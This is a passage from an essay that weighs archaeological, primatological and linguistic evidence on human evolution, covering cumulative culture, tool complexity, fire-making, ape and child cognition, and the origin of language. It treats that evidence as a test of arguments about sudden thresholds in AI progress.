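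A questionnaire afterwards showed that 25 of the 28 had never seen anyone knap, and two of these had not known that stone tools existed. All 25 still used knapping techniques, and 22 made and used a cutting tool without help. Across all participants, the first attempt that could have produced a tool came after about 21 minutes on average. The untaught participants also rediscovered all four techniques that archaeologists attribute to the earliest toolmakers, including hitting a core held in the hand, smashing it on an anvil and throwing it.

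Snyder and colleagues conclude that the earliest stone tools are not clear evidence of cumulative culture, and that researchers should date its start later unless new evidence turns up. They suggest that early hominins had a "minimal culture", in which individuals learned from each other where to find good stone and carcasses but worked out how to make the tools alone.

The experiment shows only that this account is possible. The participants had brains about three times the size of an early toolmaker's, and they had grown up with knives and scissors, so they already knew what sharp edges were for. Their flakes also differed slightly from archaeological ones, and nobody has shown that an untaught person would reach the level of skill seen at some early sites.

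Research on other primates only partly answers the objection about brain size. Untrained orangutans have spontaneously struck stones against hard surfaces, but chimpanzees in similar tests did not make or use flakes. Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues (2025) found in *Flake production* that capuchin monkeys in Brazil produce sharp flakes by accident while cracking nuts. Perhaps the first hominin toolmakers only had to notice that accidental flakes were useful.

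### Handaxes, prepared cores and hafting

A handaxe is a large cutting tool flaked on both faces. Handaxes define the Acheulean, the tool tradition that followed the Oldowan and lasted well over a million years. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* (2026) compares how deeply chimpanzees and human toolmakers nest one routine inside another in their sequences of actions. Chimpanzee and Oldowan sequences overlapped on this measure, while Acheulean sequences were clearly deeper than both. If nesting is the right thing to measure, an important change came with handaxes, about 1.8 million years ago.

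With a prepared core, the knapper first shapes the stone so that a later blow will remove a flake of a planned form. The early stages of this work serve no purpose without the later ones. The same is true of hafting, which means fixing a stone to a handle. The maker must prepare the stone, the shaft and usually some adhesive before joining them. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that hafting is extremely difficult to learn just by watching, and that such tools must therefore have developed over several generations. On this basis it places the earliest cumulative culture between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago.

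People built some new techniques out of existing ones rather than simply replacing them, and the excavators of Jaljulia in Israel regard their site as an early case. Knappers there also struck large flakes from handaxes in the way that others struck them from prepared cores, according to *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank*.

### Counting the steps

In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, the archaeologists Paige and Perreault (2024) tried to find out when toolmaking first went beyond what one person could invent. They counted the distinct steps used to make each tool, which they call procedural units. *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years* (Paige and Perreault, 2023) lists 33 of these units, including striking with a hard hammer, rotating the core, heating the stone so that it flakes better and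 shaping the base of a tool into a tang. Paige and Perreault read published descriptions of finds from 100 sites and used a written codebook to mark each step as present or absent.

To interpret the counts, they needed to know how many steps are possible without cumulative culture. For comparison, they used tools made by other primates, tools made by people with no experience of knapping (including the participants in Snyder and colleagues' experiment), and tools made by an experimenter removing flakes at random. According to Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*, these tools usually took one to six steps.

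| Period (years ago) | Steps per toolmaking sequence |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 | 5 to 18 |

A sharpened flake from Ethiopia, 2.6 million years old, took three steps to make. Many tools from the last of the three periods took more than ten. Paige and Perreault reasoned that a species dependent on cumulative culture should make tools well beyond the range of complexity in the comparisons, and that complexity should then rise quickly, since each generation could add to what it inherited. They found both patterns only after about 600,000 years ago, in the Middle Pleistocene. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that hearths, living spaces and wooden structures also become more common in the same period.

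This date is probably earlier than the split between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*. Neanderthal tools took between 9 and 13 steps to make, and some were more complex than the blades *Homo sapiens* made at the time. So if cumulative culture was the decisive threshold, at least two human species had crossed it, but only one of them later built cities.

The test is better at detecting cumulative culture than at ruling it out. A tool that takes fifteen steps to make is good evidence that its maker inherited knowledge, but one that takes five could come from a lone inventor or from a long tradition of making simple tools. That is why Paige and Perreault say "at least" 600,000 years. Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle of central Africa make a brush-tipped probe for catching termites in up to six steps. *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige 2022) treats this as a possible simple form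 of cumulative culture, although its complexity does not exceed the comparison range.

The estimated date also varies widely within Paige's own work. In his earlier dissertation, he compared 1,197 collections of tools and concluded that hominins were relying on cumulative culture by about 2 million years ago. He looked separately for a sudden rise in the rate of innovation. The best-supported dates for it fell within the last million years, but he warned that dating errors and the large number of recent sites could have affected them. The later dataset has no sites from South America, West Africa or most of Asia. Its count also doesn't correct for collection size, although a rare technique is more likely to turn up in a large collection than in a small one.

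Even so, counting steps is better than assuming that technology grows more complex. *Complexity and technological evolution* points out that much of the usual evidence for that assumption, such as a rising number of scientific discoveries, doesn't measure complexity.

The timing also fits the fossils fairly well. In Gingerich's data, brain growth resumed about 700,000 years ago, and the rise in tool complexity began soon afterwards. This is what one would expect if culture and brains were each increasing the need for the other, though two rough dates are weak evidence. The "rapid" increase was still slow on a human timescale. Its early part lasted some 300,000 years, and by about 300,000 years ago tools were twice as complex as those chimpanzees use to hammer open nuts.

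### Using fire and making it

A hominin who can keep a fire burning but not light one depends on lightning or a neighbour for it, while one who can light a fire can cook and keep warm anywhere. Archaeologists struggle to establish even that hominins used fire, because wildfires also burn sediment and stone. Two sites in Kenya have traces of burning from about 1.5 million years ago, but *The discovery of fire by humans* notes that the baked clay at one of them, Chesowanja, could have come from a natural fire nearby.

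The oldest good evidence of fire-making is more than 400,000 years old and comes from a former clay pit at Barnham in eastern England. According to the University of Liverpool's *Research shows humans making fire 350,000 years earlier than thought* (2025), a team led by the British Museum found a patch of heated clay, handaxes shattered by heat and two small pieces of iron pyrite, a mineral that gives off sparks when struck with flint. The team spent four years showing that the clay had not burned naturally. Science News' *Neandertals mastered fire-making tools 400,000 years ago* reports that the occupants, probably early Neanderthals, lit fires there several times. Nature Asia (2025) suggests that making fire also helped people produce the glue for hafted tools.

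The oldest previous evidence of fire-making was about 50,000 years old and came from Neanderthal sites in northern France, so the excavation at Barnham made the known history of fire-making eight times as long. The French evidence, wear marks on flint handaxes, was itself disputed. *Neandertal fire-making technology inferred from microwear analysis* attributes the marks to blows with pyrite. *Use it or lose it* objects that nobody had found pyrite on those handaxes, and that the person who made the experimental marks for comparison knew what they were supposed to look like. Barnham makes it much harder to maintain that the skill arrived with *Homo sapiens*, though it does not settle whether all later Neanderthals could make fire.

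### Was there a human revolution?

Behavioural modernity is a disputed label for a set of behaviours, such as making ornaments, exchanging goods over long distances and using complex tools, that archaeologists once thought had appeared together late in prehistory. In the best-known explanation, the archaeologist Richard Klein proposed that a genetic change about 50,000 years ago reorganised the brain without altering its size or shape, and probably made fully modern language possible. On his account, people then produced art and new kinds of tools and spread rapidly out of Africa. If Klein is right, a tiny biological change transformed what humans could do within a few thousand years, which is very nearly the precedent required by the argument for a threshold in AI progress.

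Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000) that the apparent revolution came mostly from focusing on Europe, where *Homo sapiens* arrived late with skills it already had. In Africa the same behaviours appeared one at a time and far earlier. They dated blades and ground pigment to about 280,000 years ago, and the transport of materials over long distances to about 140,000 years ago. Later finds have mostly strengthened their case. People at Olorgesailie in Kenya were using pigments and bringing in obsidian from far away about 300,000 years ago, and shell beads from Bizmoune Cave in Morocco are more than 140,000 years old.

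Neanderthals are also a problem for Klein's argument. American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* describes pigments, pierced beads and burials that researchers have linked to them. It also recounts how a genetic variant that might have explained modern behaviour later turned up in Neanderthal DNA.

Some writers still defend a late and fairly sudden change in behaviour. Scientific American's *New Twist Added to the Role of Culture in Human Evolution* argues that the earliest clearly symbolic objects are two engraved pieces of ochre from Blombos Cave in South Africa, about 77,000 years old. It reasons that a regular geometric pattern probably encodes something, whereas beads and pigments need not be symbolic. New tools typically appeared partway through a species' existence and not at its beginning, and the essay suggests that symbolic thought did too, when a cultural trigger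 such as the invention of language acted on a species that already had the necessary brain.

Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, returned to the question with two more decades of African finds. They rejected the ideas that modern behaviour came as a package, that it built up gradually across the whole continent, and that it followed directly from changes in the brain. Innovations appeared at different times in different regions, lasted for very different periods and often vanished again. Their conclusion goes against both Klein's view and the steady accumulation that many readers had taken from McBrearty and Brooks.

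Klein's hypothesis is difficult to refute outright, because a mutation that changed only the brain's internal organisation would not show in fossils, and supporters of the hypothesis can dismiss each early bead as a rare exception. Genetics offers a better test. The ancestors of some southern African peoples began to separate from everyone else's ancestors more than 200,000 years ago, and their descendants have the same abilities as other people. Either those abilities are older than the separation, or the mutation later spread to every human population through interbreeding. The second explanation is possible, but there is no independent evidence that such a spread happened.

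### How the evidence distorts the curve

Most of what early humans made has rotted. The psychologist Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that ropes, nets and wooden structures could have been part of an earlier cumulative culture and left no trace. Pyrite also decays in humid air, so most fire-making kits have probably disappeared. Stepka, Azuri and colleagues detected traces of ancient fire at a site in Israel that had no visible signs of burning (*Hidden signatures of early fire at Evron Quarry (1.0 to 0.8 Mya)*, 2022). Other old sites may hold similar traces that nobody has looked for.

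Uneven excavation can make a constant behaviour look like a sudden one. Suppose a skill leaves a recognisable trace at one site in a hundred, and that people practised it equally often in two periods. The chance of finding it at least once among *n* sites is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is about 18 percent if archaeologists have dug 20 sites from the earlier period and over 99 percent if they have dug 500 from the later one. The skill will probably seem to have begun in the later period, as will other skills that leave equally rare traces, so a whole package will seem to have arrived at once. This is a serious worry for Klein's revolution in particular, because archaeologists excavated many more sites in Europe than in Africa for most of the twentieth century.

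Some traditions also disappeared, which makes the record harder to interpret. The finely worked stone points of the Still Bay tradition appear in southern Africa about 77,000 years ago and are gone by about 70,000 years ago. If groups often lost skills, perhaps because they were too small to maintain them, an early example shows that someone had an ability but not that humans in general used it from then on. Fire-making may be an example. There is little or no direct evidence of it for the 350,000 years between Barnham and the French sites. Hominins may have lost and reinvented the skill several times, or they may have practised it throughout without leaving traces that survived.

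These problems mostly make innovations look later and more tightly bunched than they were. As with skulls, the record can also blur a quick change, because a layer of sediment may mix remains from many centuries. Archaeology therefore cannot rule out a rapid change within one group, but it provides little evidence that a complete set of new behaviours appeared everywhere at once.

### When did power over the environment grow?

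More complex tools do not automatically bring more power. Population is a cruder measure than tool complexity, but it reflects how much food and safety people could obtain. The usual figures for early prehistory come from the ecologist Edward Deevey, who estimated in 1960 that about 125,000 hominins were alive a million years ago and about 1 million were alive 300,000 years ago. He multiplied assumed densities by the area that hominins occupied, so these are educated guesses. Estimates for later periods are typically about 5 million people at the start of farming and 1 billion in 1800. These figures give the average time the population took to double.

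| Period | Growth in population | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million to 10,000 years ago | 125,000 to 5 million | about 190,000 years |
| 10,000 years ago to 1800 | 5 million to 1 billion | about 1,300 years |
| 1800 to today | 1 billion to over 8 billion | about 75 years |

Hanson's growth modes describe the same history in terms of economic output. A growth mode is a long period in which output doubles at a roughly constant rate. He identifies three, which began with humans about 2 million years ago, with farming and with industry. He estimates that output doubled about every 250,000 years in the first, 900 years in the second and 15 years in the third, although world output currently takes closer to 25 years to double. By these estimates, growth became almost 300 times faster with farming and about 60 times faster again with industry. Hanson has suggested that another transition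 of this size could make the economy double within weeks.

Three modes are a small sample from which to predict a fourth, and the evidence for the earliest is especially weak because it depends on figures like Deevey's. But Hanson's numbers show how a threshold might pass unnoticed. A doubling time of 250,000 years means growth of about 0.007 percent per generation, which is equivalent to a *k* of 1.00007 in the nuclear reaction described earlier. No observer could have distinguished this growth from a steady ape population, and genetic diversity suggests that for long periods human ancestors were no more numerous than the ancestors of chimpanzees.

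Humans affected their surroundings before they farmed. Many large animals died out in Australia and the Americas after people arrived, though researchers disagree about how much of this was due to climate. Still, nearly all the growth in population came in the last 10,000 years, when brains were no longer getting bigger.

### Modern brains without modern power

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding uses this delay to object to the AI argument. Most of the vast difference between humans and chimpanzees arose between the time of early humans and today, long after the lineages split, as people developed language, writing, mathematics and machines, each of which made the others easier to develop. The first humans presumably had roughly the same potential to learn physics as people now, but nobody could teach it to them. Vinding concludes that anyone who credits the whole difference to individual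 brains will expect far too much from improving an individual machine, and so will overestimate the chance of a sudden takeoff by a single AI system.

How long the delay was depends on what counts as a modern brain. In *When did humans evolve to become fully human?*, Longrich notes that modern-looking people appear about 300,000 years ago, while many researchers date complex artefacts to only 50,000 or 60,000 years ago, and suggests that brains may have become modern first. Simon Neubauer and his colleagues reported in 2018 that *Homo sapiens* had a brain of modern size by 300,000 years ago, but that its rounded shape reached the present range only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Nobody knows whether the change in shape affected thinking. Even if it did, farming began some 25,000 years after the latest of these dates.

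The origins of farming support Vinding more directly. People in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas took up farming independently, within several thousand years of each other, after the last Ice Age ended. Some of these populations had been apart for tens of thousands of years, so a new mutation can hardly explain why they all started in the same period. They already had the ability to farm, and a warmer, more stable climate probably made farming worthwhile.

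One reply is that all of this, from stone tools to spacecraft, was still extremely fast by evolutionary standards. The 300,000 years since the earliest *Homo sapiens* are 0.06 percent of the time since the Cambrian, and the 10,000 years since the first farms are only about 400 generations. A brain would grow by less than 1 percent in 400 generations under the formula that Du and colleagues used for selection of ordinary strength.

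The reply is correct about the speed, but the speed does not show that a change in the brain caused the jump. The last 10,000 years were fast because people no longer had to wait for genes to change. A defender of the AI argument can accept this and treat the modern brain as an overhang, which is a stock of unused resources that someone can exploit quickly once a missing piece is in place. On this view, the missing piece was accumulated knowledge. But that knowledge took hundreds of thousands of years to accumulate, so people used up the overhang very slowly at first.

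Vinding's objection also has a limit, because a change that is gradual for the people causing it can still be sudden for others. Farming spread over thousands of years, and few farmers would have noticed much difference between their lives and their grandparents'. But wild animals whose habitats became fields had to rely mainly on natural selection to adapt, and for many of them a few thousand years was too short.

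## Are humans better individual thinkers than other apes, or better at learning from others?

Humans had modern brains long before they had modern power, which suggests that people achieve little without earlier discoveries to build on. But a human without those discoveries might still think better than a chimpanzee. AI Impacts named this individual superiority as one of the two findings that could make the argument from human origins compelling, and psychologists have looked for it by giving apes and young children the same problems.

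### Toddlers and apes

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested two competing explanations of human intelligence. The general intelligence hypothesis is that a larger brain makes humans better at every kind of thinking, so they remember more, learn faster and plan further ahead. The cultural intelligence hypothesis is that humans evolved special social skills for learning from others, communicating with them and working out what they intend. On this view, children have these skills early and use them to learn everything else, including mathematics, from the people around them, so a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

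If humans have greater general intelligence than other apes, toddlers should outperform apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. But if the cultural hypothesis is right, children at some age well before school should outperform apes only on social tasks.

The team tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees at African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. Each did 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. In the physical tasks they had to keep track of a hidden reward as it moved, choose the larger of two quantities, or reach food with a stick. In the social tasks they had to copy the solution to a problem, follow someone's gaze, or recognise what a person was trying and failing to do. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

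| Type of task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' goals and gaze | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| **All social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |

This is close to what the cultural hypothesis predicts. Tomasello and Moll (2010) add that the data showed no general factor, meaning that individuals who did well on one kind of task did not tend to do well on all the others. They conclude that the human difference is not "a simple function of more cerebral horsepower".

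The averages oversimplify the result. Social learning makes up a third of the social score, but it was tested with only one task of three trials. Without it, the children's lead over chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20, which is still large. The tie on causality is more misleading. Chimpanzees scored 74 percent and children 23 percent on using a stick, a task with only one trial. On the other three causality tasks, which included working out from a noise where a reward was hidden, children averaged 80 percent and chimpanzees 63 percent.

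Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern could also arise because humans are unusually good at understanding hidden causes of every kind, including other people's thoughts. *The elephant in the room* defends the related view that technical reasoning is what lets people keep acquiring and improving technology. If either view is right, individual minds improved at something more general than dealing with other people.

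These tasks may also measure intelligence only coarsely. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons and found their results largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Apes may be no better than monkeys at such problems, but if the tests are too coarse to detect a real difference between a baboon and a chimpanzee, they could also miss one between a chimpanzee and a child.

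### The problem of age

The chimpanzees were between 3 and 21 years old, with an average age of 10, so many were much closer to maturity than the children. According to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007), the researchers chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees. The tie on physical tasks was therefore partly a result of that choice. The new finding was that children of that age are already far ahead on social tasks.

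Someone who thinks humans have greater general intelligence can reply that human social skills develop first. A six-year-old would probably beat a chimpanzee on the physical tasks too. But a six-year-old has also spent years counting, building and asking questions, so nobody could tell how much of the lead came from a better brain. It is even harder to tell with educated adults, who solve problems using number words, diagrams and habits of argument that other people invented.

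There seems to be no age at which humans and other apes can be compared fairly as individual thinkers, because young children have immature brains and older children have already absorbed a culture. Raising a child without culture would be cruel, and it wouldn't settle the question, because the child would also lack the affection, play and conversation that a developing brain needs.

Arguments about AI sometimes include the claim that a human and a chimpanzee have virtually the same individual intelligence and differ only in imitation. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online discussion of the comparison between apes and AI, includes one contributor's argument for this claim, which is that feral children behave no more intelligently than chimpanzees. That evidence is weak, and chimpanzees raised by humans are evidence against the claim. Several grew up in human homes in the twentieth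 century, and none came close to acquiring what a human child acquires there. A human upbringing is therefore not enough without a human brain, but this doesn't tell us whether the brain's main advantage is in thinking or in learning from others.

### A puzzle box with three stages

Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, tested whether groups of children, apes or monkeys could build on their own discoveries. They made a box that opened in three stages, each with a better reward. The first stage required sliding a door, the second pressing a button so the door could slide further, and the third turning a dial. The rewards were carrot, apple and then grapes for the apes and monkeys, and increasingly attractive stickers for the children.

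| | Time with the box | Reached stage 2 only | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 children aged three and four, in eight groups | 2.5 hours per group | 4 | 15 |
| 33 chimpanzees, in four groups | 30 hours per group | 4 | 1 |
| One group of capuchin monkeys | 53 hours | 2 | 0 |

In four further groups of chimpanzees, the team trained one female to open all three stages, but her companions did little better. The children taught each other 23 times, with instructions such as "push that button there", and gave away 215 of the stickers they had won. No chimpanzee or capuchin taught or voluntarily gave away food. Every child who reached the third stage had received teaching or gifts, or had mostly copied what others did.

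The experiment also tested several explanations unrelated to intelligence. High-ranking chimpanzees did not monopolise the box, low-ranking chimpanzees got as much attention as high-ranking ones when they used it, and animals that had found the first solution kept exploring. Dean and colleagues concluded that cumulative culture depends on teaching, imitation and generosity together.

They based this partly on the finding that children who received more help got further. But a child's progress correlated even more strongly with how often other children stole the child's stickers, presumably because successful children had more to steal. Children who spent more time at the box may likewise have attracted more teaching and gifts, so the correlations do not show how much the help contributed.

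The primatologist Victoria Horner raised a different objection in National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, which was that the animals were working for food and the children were not. She asked whether the children would have been so easy-going if the reward had been candy. She also pointed out that chimpanzees imitate and help each other in other settings.

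*Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues, 2020) reports the first test of whether children could open the box alone. Nine of the 35 children tested reached the third stage within 20 minutes, without any demonstration. Fifteen had done so in groups, but chance could explain the difference. Being in a group mainly helped children get started, since 19 of those tested alone never opened the first stage, compared with 8 of those in groups.

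About a quarter of the children solved the box alone in 20 minutes, so it did not require cumulative culture in the sense of a solution that no individual could find. The result also supports the view that humans are better individual thinkers, because only one of 33 chimpanzees solved the box after 30 hours in a group. Teaching during the test can't explain this difference, but what the children knew beforehand could. Three-year-olds know about buttons and dials, and an adult had told them that the box held three kinds of sticker.

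Young children do not reliably build on what others have done either. In *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* (Reindl and Tennie, 2018), children built towers in chains, where each child could learn from the ones before. The towers did not improve beyond what children could build alone. If a short experiment can fail to detect cumulative culture in human children, a similar failure by chimpanzees is weak evidence that they are incapable of it.

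### Can chimpanzees copy what they cannot invent?

Claudio Tennie, who worked on both of these studies of children and on the earlier experiment with untaught toolmakers, has proposed a more specific limit on what apes learn from each other. He thinks they learn from each other what to use and where to use it, but each ape works out the know-how, meaning how to perform the technique, for itself. A whole group can end up with the same habit because similar animals solve the same problem in the same way. Tennie calls the set of techniques that any member of a species could invent under the right conditions the species' "zone of latent solutions".

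The main evidence is that captive apes reinvent techniques that seemed to be traditions. For instance, chimpanzees have worked out how to crack nuts, and gorillas how to eat nettles, without seeing it done. In *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use*, five chimpanzees tested alone invented part of a multi-step method of modifying a tool, and some in an untaught group eventually found the whole method. Apes also fail to copy some techniques that they don't invent. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make*, four chimpanzees were shown six kinds of demonstration but never learned to make and use stone flakes. However, that test was small and rather artificial, because it involved only four adults and the demonstrators were human.

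van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, put Tennie's view to a harder test. They gave two groups of chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary, 66 animals in all, a box that worked like a vending machine. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open against a spring, drop the ball into a hole and let the drawer close. Peanuts then fell out.

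None of the 66 chimpanzees solved the task in three months, although many tried. If each had had an independent 5 percent chance of finding the solution in that time, the probability that all would fail would have been 0.95^66, or about 3 percent. The task was evidently very hard for them, but not necessarily impossible. The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch. Within two months 14 more chimpanzees had learned the skill, each after seeing at least nine successes. But a chimpanzee called Renate saw 406 successes and never learned it.

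In the second phase, unlike the first, the box stood at the edge of the enclosure and a person handed out the peanuts. But animals that had seen others succeed more often also tended to learn sooner, which a change of location would not explain. A statistical model gave a range of 18.5 to 100 percent for the share of learning due to observation.

A weaker form of Tennie's view is still consistent with this result. A chimpanzee might have watched and learned only that the ball and the drawer mattered, then discovered the rest by trial and error. Van Leeuwen and colleagues say that further experiments must determine which kind of copying took place. Still, the idea that apes can learn from others only what they could have learned alone now looks doubtful.

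Bumblebees have passed a similar test. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside before it could push a red one and reach sugar water. Three colonies had access to these boxes for 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. Even the demonstrators learned only after the researchers put a temporary reward under the blue tab. Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees learned the whole sequence from a demonstrator, without getting a reward for the first step.

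The bees probably learned through a simple mechanism. Some demonstrators pushed the tabs in two separate movements, and none of the five bees that watched them learned. Others squeezed past both tabs in a single movement, and five of their ten observers learned. Bridges and colleagues suggest that an observer following close behind squeezed through as well, making the right movement without having to imitate it. The squeeze also brought the first push closer in time to the reward, which made it easier for the bee to connect the two.

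Many researchers had treated the ability to learn from others what one could not invent alone as the mark of human culture. Bumblebees can do this with a brain of about a million neurons, yet no one has found culture of any kind in wild bumblebees of the species tested. Either this ability is too low a standard, or it matters only when a species also has other abilities and opportunities.

### Opportunities to learn

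One such opportunity is contact with other groups. *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues, 2024) compared tool use at different sites with genetic traces of past migration. According to the University of Zurich, when one site had a complex set of tools and another had simpler versions of it, the genetic evidence indicated that migrating females had connected the two. This suggests that chimpanzees built the complex versions by adding to simpler ones brought from elsewhere. The evidence is indirect because nobody saw the additions happen, and connected groups may also live in similar habitats and face similar problems.

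Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, argue that social life limits chimpanzees more than intelligence does. A male chimpanzee may see about 20 other adult males use tools in his lifetime, while a hunter-gatherer may see more than 300. Female chimpanzees usually move to a new group only once and arrive with low rank, so they have little chance to pass on what they know. Hunter-gatherer families move camp every 16 days on average and live among many people who are not their relatives.

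If this is the main difference, a modest change in social organisation could have started the human rise with little change in individual thinking ability. The puzzle-box experiment is some evidence against this being the main difference, because captive chimpanzees made little progress even though rank did not seem to hold them back. But the experiment tested small groups over a few days or weeks, so it could not show what contact among hundreds of individuals over generations might do.

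### Cumulative or open-ended?

Researchers disagree about how rare cumulative culture is partly because they define it differently. Reindl and colleagues distinguish between definitions that require only gradual improvement through learning and definitions that also require a product no individual could achieve alone. Homing pigeons meet the less demanding standard, because pairs flew more efficient routes home as experimenters repeatedly replaced one member with a newcomer. But a single pigeon could in principle have found the same route, and the improvement is limited because no route can be shorter than a straight line.

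In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argue that human culture differs from animal culture in having no obvious ceiling. People can keep combining old techniques into new ones, which can then become parts of others. They argue that animals also have traditions that accumulate changes and pass on accurately, so neither feature can explain why humans are so dominant. Morgan and Feldman suggest that open-ended culture depends on being able to hold a long sequence of actions in mind, with smaller goals nested inside larger ones.

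The proposal fits the evidence from bees, pigeons and chimpanzees better than a strict line between species with and without cumulative culture, but it is harder to test, because no experiment can run long enough to show that a tradition can develop without limit. It also gives individual thinking a larger role again. If open-ended culture depends on nested planning, a change in how each person thinks may have come first, even though its largest effects appeared only when many people pooled their results.

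### Why the credit cannot be divided

All these accounts are compatible with some change in individual minds, but not always the kind that the argument about AI depends on. Better technical reasoning or nested planning would improve individual thinking, and a defender of the argument could expect something comparable in a machine. Better copying would be a narrower improvement. It would help each person learn from others, but what they gained would depend on what there was to learn. Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate* quotes van Leeuwen as saying that humans have a much stronger inclination towards social learning, which would be a difference of degree. Such a difference could still have large consequences if skills begin to accumulate only once copying is accurate enough.

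Evolution may have improved individual thinking and social learning together, because the good memory and self-control that help an animal learn from skilled companions also help it solve problems alone. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) tested this idea on two species of zoo orangutan in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*. Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones, though both lived in similar conditions. This is what we would expect if social life gradually selects for better individual thinkers, but two species are a very small sample, and they differ in other ways.

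Even if we knew everything about the brain and culture, we couldn't give each a fixed share of the credit for human ability, because their shares can depend on which is counted first, and neither order is more correct. Suppose, for illustration, that ability is brain quality multiplied by available culture, and that a chimpanzee scores 1 on both while a human scores 3 for brain and 10 for culture. If the brain improves first, it raises ability from 1 to 3, and culture then raises it from 3 to 30, so culture seems to account for nearly all the gain. If culture comes first, it raises ability from 1 to 10, and the brain then raises it from 10 to 30, so the brain seems to account for most of the gain. A forecast about AI should consider how much improving a mind raises ability when the culture already exists. In this example, the increase is 20, ten times what it would be without the culture.

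## Was language the decisive step, and did it appear suddenly?

Language is the usual candidate for the change that set humans apart, because it helps people both think and learn from one another. Its value as evidence about AI depends partly on how it arose. If one mutation produced it, a tiny biological change transformed what an ape could do. But if it developed over half a million years or more, the human case looks much less like the discovery of a single missing ingredient.

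### What language adds to imitation

People who learn by imitation can copy only what they see someone do. Language also lets them learn about things that are absent, such as a waterhole two days' walk away, last year's drought or a trap that nobody has built yet. They can also learn things that are dangerous to demonstrate, such as which berries are poisonous.

Speakers can also combine words to say things nobody has said before. With 50 nouns and 20 verbs, the pattern "noun, verb, noun" gives 50,000 possible messages (50 × 20 × 50) from 70 words. An animal with a separate call for each message would have to learn 50,000 calls. Because one sentence can contain another, as in "she thinks the leopard took the goat", the number of possible messages is unlimited.

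Language also makes teaching easier and more accurate, since a few words can direct a learner to the step that matters. In 2015 Thomas Morgan and his colleagues had 184 adults pass on simple toolmaking in five ways, from examining finished tools to spoken instruction. Teaching helped, and spoken teaching helped most, but merely watching someone brought no clear improvement. Early toolmakers may still have managed without language, because untaught people can work out the simplest techniques without help. Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues (2014) argue in *How Could Language Have Evolved?* that people can pass on even later stone-working techniques by imitation alone.

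### One small change

The linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick, who helped write that essay, are the best-known defenders of a sudden origin. They reduce the core of grammar to one operation, called Merge, which combines two items into a set. *The* and *apples* become {*the*, *apples*}. Merge can then work on its own output to give {*ate*, {*the*, *apples*}}, and so on without limit.

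Merge also explains how one word in a human language can have two roles in a sentence. In "guess what boys eat", *what* introduces the question and stands for the thing eaten. Merge produces both roles by combining {*boys*, {*eat*, *what*}} with the *what* it already contains, which gives {*what*, {*boys*, {*eat*, *what*}}}. People normally pronounce only the first *what*.

In *Why Only Us* (2016), Berwick and Chomsky suggest that a minor mutation slightly rewired one person's brain and gave that person Merge. On their view, Merge helped the person think, whether or not anyone else could understand. Chomsky described the change to MIT News as "a very small change which had large effects". According to Studdert-Kennedy and Terrace's (2017) review of the book, Berwick and Chomsky date the mutation to about 80,000 years ago. Bolhuis and colleagues put the origin of language between 70,000 and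 100,000 years ago.

They chose this period mainly because the earliest objects they accept as symbolic are about 100,000 years old. They also point out that any healthy child can learn any human language, so the ability can hardly have changed since it appeared. That is a good reason to think the ability was complete before human populations separated, but an ability that was already ancient by then would be just as uniform today.

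### Many old abilities

Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argue that something like modern language is at least as old as the common ancestor of humans and Neanderthals, who lived about half a million years ago. Arnon, Carmel and colleagues (2025), in *What enables human language?*, offer a framework for explaining how language could have developed over so long a time. They treat it as a set of abilities with separate histories. Some of these abilities may therefore be very old even if the full combination is recent. One is learning new sounds by ear, which apes do poorly but some birds, bats, seals, whales and elephants can do. Another is the urge to share information, which other animals rarely show.

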